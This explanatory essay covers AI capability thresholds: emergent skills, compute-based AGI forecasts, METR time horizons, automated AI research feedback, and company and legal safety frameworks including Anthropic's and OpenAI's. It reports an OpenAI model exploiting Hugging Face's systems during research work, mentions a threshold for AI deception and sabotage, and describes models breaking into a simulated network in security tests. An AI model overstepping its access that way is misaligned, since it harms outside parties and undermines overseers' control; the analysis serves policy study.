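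Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why the wait before a jump can be long. A model that had to find a few relevant positions in a long sequence sometimes made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but it started to learn within about 100 when the researchers steered its attention towards those positions. Adding attention heads also helped, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. That would explain why larger models tend to learn such skills sooner.

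These jumps result partly from looking at one example at a time. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different examples of a task at different training steps, so an average over many examples would rise less steeply. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced most of these training runs, concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The two findings are compatible because models that acquire particular skills at different times can still perform similarly overall.

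Some skills also come and go during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that switch back and forth between ways of generalising. The switching appears even when the researchers directly compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers, although the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. One successful test midway through training may therefore not show whether the finished model will have the skill.

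*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) offers a weaker case. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250, the number of different non-words it produced peaked and began to fall, and the average length of its real words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The loss curve stayed smooth. Hong and Hong argue that the Stanford criticism doesn't apply because their measures are continuous, but they computed those measures from text in which the model always wrote its most probable next character. That rule is all-or-nothing, because a letter whose probability rises from 49 to 51% can go from never appearing to always appearing. One passage also places the transition near epoch 350, so it may have been less sudden than the title implies.

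### From small models to frontier systems

Baherwani and colleagues limit their claims to elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Nanda and colleagues studied a single arithmetic task. The most advanced models are far larger and learn a great many skills at once, which could hide jumps without preventing them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn separate skills one by one, starting with those they need most often. Suppose the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that lacking a skill costs the same amount of loss each time it is needed. After n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

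1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + … ≈ 1/n

This is a smooth power law, even though the model learns each skill all at once. The 101st skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, too little to notice on a graph. As in the reef example, the total changes smoothly because the thresholds are spread out.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides some direct evidence for this picture. It separated the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that the average had hidden. It is unclear whether complicated abilities, such as planning a long cyberattack, behave like single skills. An ability that draws on hundreds of skills learned at different times might improve gradually, or it might appear only once the last essential skill is learned.

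Nobody has trained a frontier model 200 times to see how much its abilities depend on luck. The Pythia results suggest that luck matters little for a skill well within a model's reach, since every seed succeeded at the larger sizes. It may matter more for skills only just within reach, which are the ones a developer would most like to foresee. If 5% of runs at a given size would produce a dangerous ability, a developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single smaller model without the ability is therefore weak evidence that models of that size cannot have it.

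## Forecasts that place AGI at a point on a scale of compute

Some forecasters treat AGI as a point on the scale of effective compute. They estimate how much compute training it would take and when a developer could afford that much. They rely on estimates because nobody can train AGI hundreds of times to see when it appears, as researchers can with a skill in a small model. Critics argue that no such point exists, because AI gains different abilities at different times and society adopts them slowly. There may still be a threshold at which AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

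### Turning compute into dates

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains that this approach treats compute as the key bottleneck, so a forecast of compute can stand in for a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

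Nobody knew how much compute AGI would need, so Ajeya Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Other comparisons fell in between. Cotra spread 90% of the probability across them and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then combined this distribution with a forecast of hardware prices, spending and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of 2052.

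A made-up example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ units of effective compute. The requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10³², with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the chance that it has reached the requirement after t years is

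Φ((27 + gt − 32)/3)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 5% of the curve lies below 10²⁷. We can discard that part, because training runs have already reached that level without producing such an AI. Scaling up the rest gives:

| Years from now | Chance if compute grows tenfold a year | Chance if it grows tenfold every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 47% | 16% |
| 10 | 95% | 47% |
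| 20 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The climate calculation for Greenland had the same form, with warming in place of compute. The main practical difference is that compute would cross its range of estimates much faster. Cotra's biological comparisons span 17 orders of magnitude, which would take 17 years to cross if compute grew tenfold a year. The published range for the AMOC spans 6.6 °C, which would take more than 260 years to cross at a quarter of a degree per decade. A forecaster can also rule out levels of compute that developers have already reached, whereas Greenland may have passed its threshold without anyone noticing.

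Both calculations assume that a threshold exists. The curve represents uncertainty only about where the threshold lies, so the probability must approach 100% if the driver keeps rising. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that no threshold existed would need to multiply every figure in the table by 0.7. Cotra's reserved 10% doesn't make this adjustment, because it covers the possibility that the requirement is higher than expected.

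### Replacing the point with a gap

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson relaxed the assumption of a single point. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and he interpolated the stages in between.

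If the remaining tasks are spread evenly across that gap on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in compute raises the share of tasks AI can do by 20 percentage points, to 40% after the first increase and 60% after the second. Each task may have a sharp threshold while the total rises steadily, as with reefs that die at widely different temperatures. The forecast still requires a level of compute at which AI can do every task, but much of the change happens before that level is reached.

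Effective compute is software efficiency, times the number of operations a dollar buys, times the dollars spent on the largest training run. If in one year software becomes 2.5 times as efficient, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and spending doubles, effective compute grows sevenfold. At that pace, the gap takes 4.7 years to cross. Davidson predicted about three years, which requires growth of more than 20-fold a year. His model accounts for rising investment and for AI speeding up research as it automates more of it.

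A gradual change can still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a change to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the points a millimetre away.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, reject the idea that reaching AGI would be an important event. They wrote during a debate about whether OpenAI's o3 model already qualified. They think the usual sceptical reply, that nobody agrees on a definition, misses the point, because such a momentous milestone should be obvious once someone has reached it. They argue that AGI marks no sudden change in AI systems' properties or effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act. Even very capable systems need new products, skills and ways of working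 before they transform an industry.

The question about obviousness is a weak test, because people can miss an important threshold, as they might miss Greenland's. The argument about adoption is stronger, because it explains why the effects of AI could be gradual even if its abilities arrived suddenly. But it applies least to AI research, because a company that builds an AI researcher can put it to work immediately, without persuading any customers.

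In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials could still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If this gap persists, a single level of general ability will describe any model poorly, and a single compute requirement for AGI will be hard to define.

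### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure of capability that doesn't require a threshold for AGI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a person needs, as a measure of difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster.

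In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The 50% line is a choice. Suppose a model with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with probability

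h/(h + t)

For a horizon of 27 hours, this gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task | Wait until it reaches 27 hours, if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | None |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 7 months |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | 15 months |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 24 months |

The real curve may be steeper or shallower, but two people could agree on every test result and still disagree by two years about when AI can do a 27-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but not a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

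Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to improve suddenly in the easier range.

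The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

They also depend heavily on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).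 METR's own tests show a similar weakness in judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

These differences support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that no single date will mark the arrival of AGI. But they don't show that progress will stay gradual, because an AI could be poor at many jobs and still be good enough at AI research to speed it up.

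### When AI research could feed itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen if AI took over the research that improves AI software. Better software would do more research, which would produce even better software. Whether this feedback accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research done so far.

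Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Let A be the quality of the software, measured by how much research it can do on those chips, and R the total research so far. In suitable units,

A = Rʳ and dR/dt = A

If r is 1, the next doubling of A requires a doubling of R. The AI researchers are now twice as productive, so it takes as long as the previous doubling did. If r is above 1, R has to grow by less than a factor of two, and the next doubling comes sooner. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four take:

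| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 16.2 months | 12 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 7.6 | 3.0 |

The dividing line is 1, as it was for the loop gain in the hothouse calculation, but here a value below 1 means that progress slows, not that it stops at a final level. This is a real threshold, and reaching it doesn't require AGI, because an AI that excelled at AI research but couldn't run a shop would be enough.

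Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. A model that Davidson and Tom Houlden published later in 2025 used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If we spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that r is above 1. Any acceleration would eventually end, because improvements run out as software approaches its physical limits.

### Limits from chips and experiments

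Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra AI labour may achieve little without extra chips. Suppose labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and research output is

√(labour × compute)

Doubling output on the same chips then takes four times the labour. If r describes the returns when both inputs grow together, progress with fixed chips accelerates only when r is above 2.

Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips could run more experiments. If the number of experiments grew as fast as the AI labour, the condition would again be r above 1. This is plausible for small experiments, but Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that some algorithms may work only at large scale, where testing them needs more compute.

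Training also takes time. In the column for r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months. If every doubling required a three-month training run, the acceleration would stop there unless developers found a way to shorten the runs.

Human work can also limit how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa considers a case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. In that case, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output, even if coding became instant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep up with its researchers' growing output of code and experiments, because the process has many potential bottlenecks.

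### Why a steady trend is not reassuring

A feedback can be too small to notice until shortly before it dominates. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and AI supplies 1 unit, which doubles every six months. After two years AI supplies 16 units, so total effort is only about 15% higher than at the start. Few measures of AI progress are precise enough to detect that increase. After four years AI supplies 256 units, and total effort is 3.5 times the original. A straight line on METR's graph during the first two years would have been compatible with the feedback later dominating or remaining small.

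METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that accelerates towards infinity. That is good evidence about those years, when people still did most of the research. The trend has since steepened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, with 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

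More direct evidence now comes from METR, which examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusions.

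Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because software is only one source of effective compute, it would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Under the square-root rule, that takes 4 to 9 times the labour, and perhaps 10 times once the easiest ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

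The speed-up surprised even forecasters who had modelled this feedback. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now expect AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development.

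Davidson separates that forecast from the question of whether feedback will keep accelerating progress. He considers the Anthropic findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling of pace counts against the strictest claims about compute bottlenecks, though weaker bottlenecks could still appear later. While AI is taking over a growing share of the work, progress can speed up even if r is below 1, because each newly automated task adds labour. The trend would clearly show whether r is above or below 1 only after AI was doing nearly all the research.

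## Danger levels in AI safety policies and laws

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its own danger levels, the one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the announcement came in an amendment to the company's share prospectus. AI companies call these levels capability thresholds. They are policy benchmarks, like the 1.5 °C limit, but a company tries to set each one at the point where a model would start to make some catastrophe much more likely, and it plans extra safeguards for models that reach it. Lawmakers have also set thresholds, mostly based on training compute.

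### What the companies' thresholds trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

1. A model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
2. A model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
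3. AI systems have enough access, independence and capacity for deception that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
4. Models could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automated research.

For the first threshold, Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous requests and protects the model's parameters from theft. For the fourth, it plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep complete logs of its AI development and publish reports that at least one independent expert reviews. It also lists stronger measures, such as security that could stop well-funded state attackers, but only as recommendations for the whole industry.

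OpenAI uses two levels in each area it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal.

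Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The April 2026 version added "tracked" levels in some areas. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes that change but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

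The companies leave a safety margin in different ways. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic used to state its margin as a number. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its current models and a threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, which Anthropic uses as an example of normal progress, the buffer lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold a year (9 × 9), and the buffer lasts about five months.

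Such a buffer also works only if the dangerous skill grows slowly across it. If we interpolate between GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, six times as much compute raises a model's score from 8% to about 62%.

Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that its methods could not confidently predict the buffer. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

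### Lines drawn in training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the law presumes, and the Commission can extend these requirements to models below the threshold.

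California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. If their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, developers of these models must publish a safety framework that includes how they define their own capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company policies such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53.

Compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed number. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then two years after someone trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, an equally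 capable model would need only 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer, which adds little or nothing to its training compute.

Nothing special happens at 10²⁵ FLOP either. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used 22% more compute than one trained with 9 × 10²⁴. If the part of the loss that training can reduce is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as in some early studies, the extra compute lowers it by only 1%.

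Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept many of these limits in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but still consider compute the best first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it. A compute threshold also spares most small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to choose the safeguards. Both laws use compute roughly this way. It is a tolerable proxy as long as someone updates the threshold, which the European Commission has the power to do.

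### Claude Opus 4: acting before a threshold is confirmed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security around the model's parameters. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but said it could not clearly rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model. Unlike the coral reef announcement, Anthropic's separated precaution from any claim that a threshold had been crossed.

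In one test described in the safety report for Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points, while people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points. The model therefore multiplied average scores by about 2.5, but the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, using opposite ends of the two ranges. The test is too imprecise to show whether a model is just above or just below an exact threshold.

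Anthropic acted when its tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. That point comes before the threshold and depends on the quality of the tests, so a company with poor tests has to act sooner. This rule makes sense if missing a real crossing would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it would be 20 times as bad, and the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth adding once the chance of a crossing exceeds 5%.

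The safeguards required at the threshold were not entirely fixed. Eight days before the release, a version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect that no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This is plausible, but a policy binds a company only loosely if the company can change the safeguards just before it needs them.

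OpenAI took a similar precaution with its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring of the model. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified the model as the first it had designated Critical. An outside analysis of the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds, and OpenAI was still defining new security requirements in the weeks when it needed them.

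### Zero Energy

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published outside evidence about Astra. Its blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes AI models' attempts to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the weakly defended network that a model first beat in April, and it lacks that network's deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

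In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it to hold for much longer. The change was abrupt compared with the testers' planning.

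It is harder to tell whether the models' skill also jumped, because a run on Zero Energy either succeeds or fails. As with answers that need every token right, a steady gain in reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, provides a useful comparison because it covers many challenges:

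| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success roughly doubled on most of these tests and more than quadrupled on one, so Astra was a large advance over Sol. But Sol already had some of the relevant skills, which its zero on Zero Energy hides. The Elite challenges show the same problem at the other end, because two zeros there don't mean that the models were equally far from solving one. (The difficulty labels are not much of a guide for AI, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.)

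Break-ins also became faster and cheaper while the success rate stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same ratio, it would need about 118 hours, and a tester who stopped its runs before then would record no successes. This is only a guess about Sol, but it shows how a time limit can make the measured success rate jump.

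The small number of runs also leaves the success rates uncertain. Eleven successes out of eleven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, using a one-sided 95% limit. If Sol failed ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26%. The gap between the models is real, but it may be smaller than 100 percentage points. Three models from one company are also too few to identify a critical scale, especially since they differ in more than training compute.

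The conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra initial access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show someone using the public version could break into a real company. If Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why it failed where the newer models succeeded. But the error could still have made the network easy enough for Astra to beat, so the test is better evidence of progress than of the models' exact capability level.

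The result is just as urgent for people who run networks, whether or not the models' skill jumped. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks more exact than the others because it involves a number, a doubling in the pace of progress. METR reviewed the part of the company's August risk report on this threshold and calculated that figures in the unredacted version implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in effective compute in a year, compared with 81-fold for a doubling.

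Nobody can measure progress that precisely. METR's plausible range for the speed-up in October was 1.3 to 3, which in the same example means 17-fold to 729-fold growth. METR thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

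Zinner gives a good reason for counting expectations. By the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind those scores is already finished, so a company that waited for them would add safeguards late. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic redacts its forecasts for future models.

### Just below the line

Suppose a company requires extra safeguards once an attack using its model has a 10% chance of succeeding, and criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. A model at 9% would enable about 90 successful attacks, and a model at 11% about 110. The first may seem safe because it falls below the threshold, but it is nearly as dangerous as the second.

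In 2026, during OpenAI's own research work, one of its models exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The harm came from a model below Critical, OpenAI's highest danger level, which the company had not yet assigned to any model.

Some dangers may also have no threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only specific harms OpenAI has named and can measure. A model could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous in a way nobody listed.

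In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue for thresholds. They think a company should, in principle, start by deciding how likely and how severe a harm is acceptable. But because risk estimates are still unreliable, they would use acceptable risk to help set capability thresholds and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Capability tests are easier to check than risk estimates. Setting a threshold in advance also gives a company time to prepare and makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

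OpenAI's actions in August support part of this argument. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These expensive steps are the kind of specific response that Kopp and colleagues found missing for most climate tipping points. But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason, so the threshold was not the only cause.

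### Why the companies keep moving their lines

Some revisions correct thresholds that turned out to be set at the wrong level or badly defined. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for a model that can copy itself and survive without help, because it no longer thought that ability, at the level first chosen, required stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it split its threshold for automated research in two. It also stopped promising to define the tests for each new safety level in advance, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In April 2025 OpenAI simplified its levels to High and Critical and moved persuasion from the framework to other policies.

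By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to tell whether its models had crossed a capability threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one for automated research, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, mainly for a different reason. The new version drops the first version's unconditional promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic argues that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be less safe. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The argument about competitors may be right, but it would apply even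 if everyone could measure the threshold perfectly, so better tests would not lead Anthropic to restore the old promise.

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the automated-research threshold again. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed by half, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. Anthropic added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In August OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework to reflect what future models can do and the environments in which they operate.

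Each of these changes may be an improvement, but together they weaken the claim that thresholds limit a company's discretion. The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy within months. Outside reviewers help if they can publish what they find.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. A legal limit would not depend on one company's restraint. But if the limit applied to the pace of progress, officials would have to measure that pace, and METR could measure it only roughly even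 with Anthropic's internal data.
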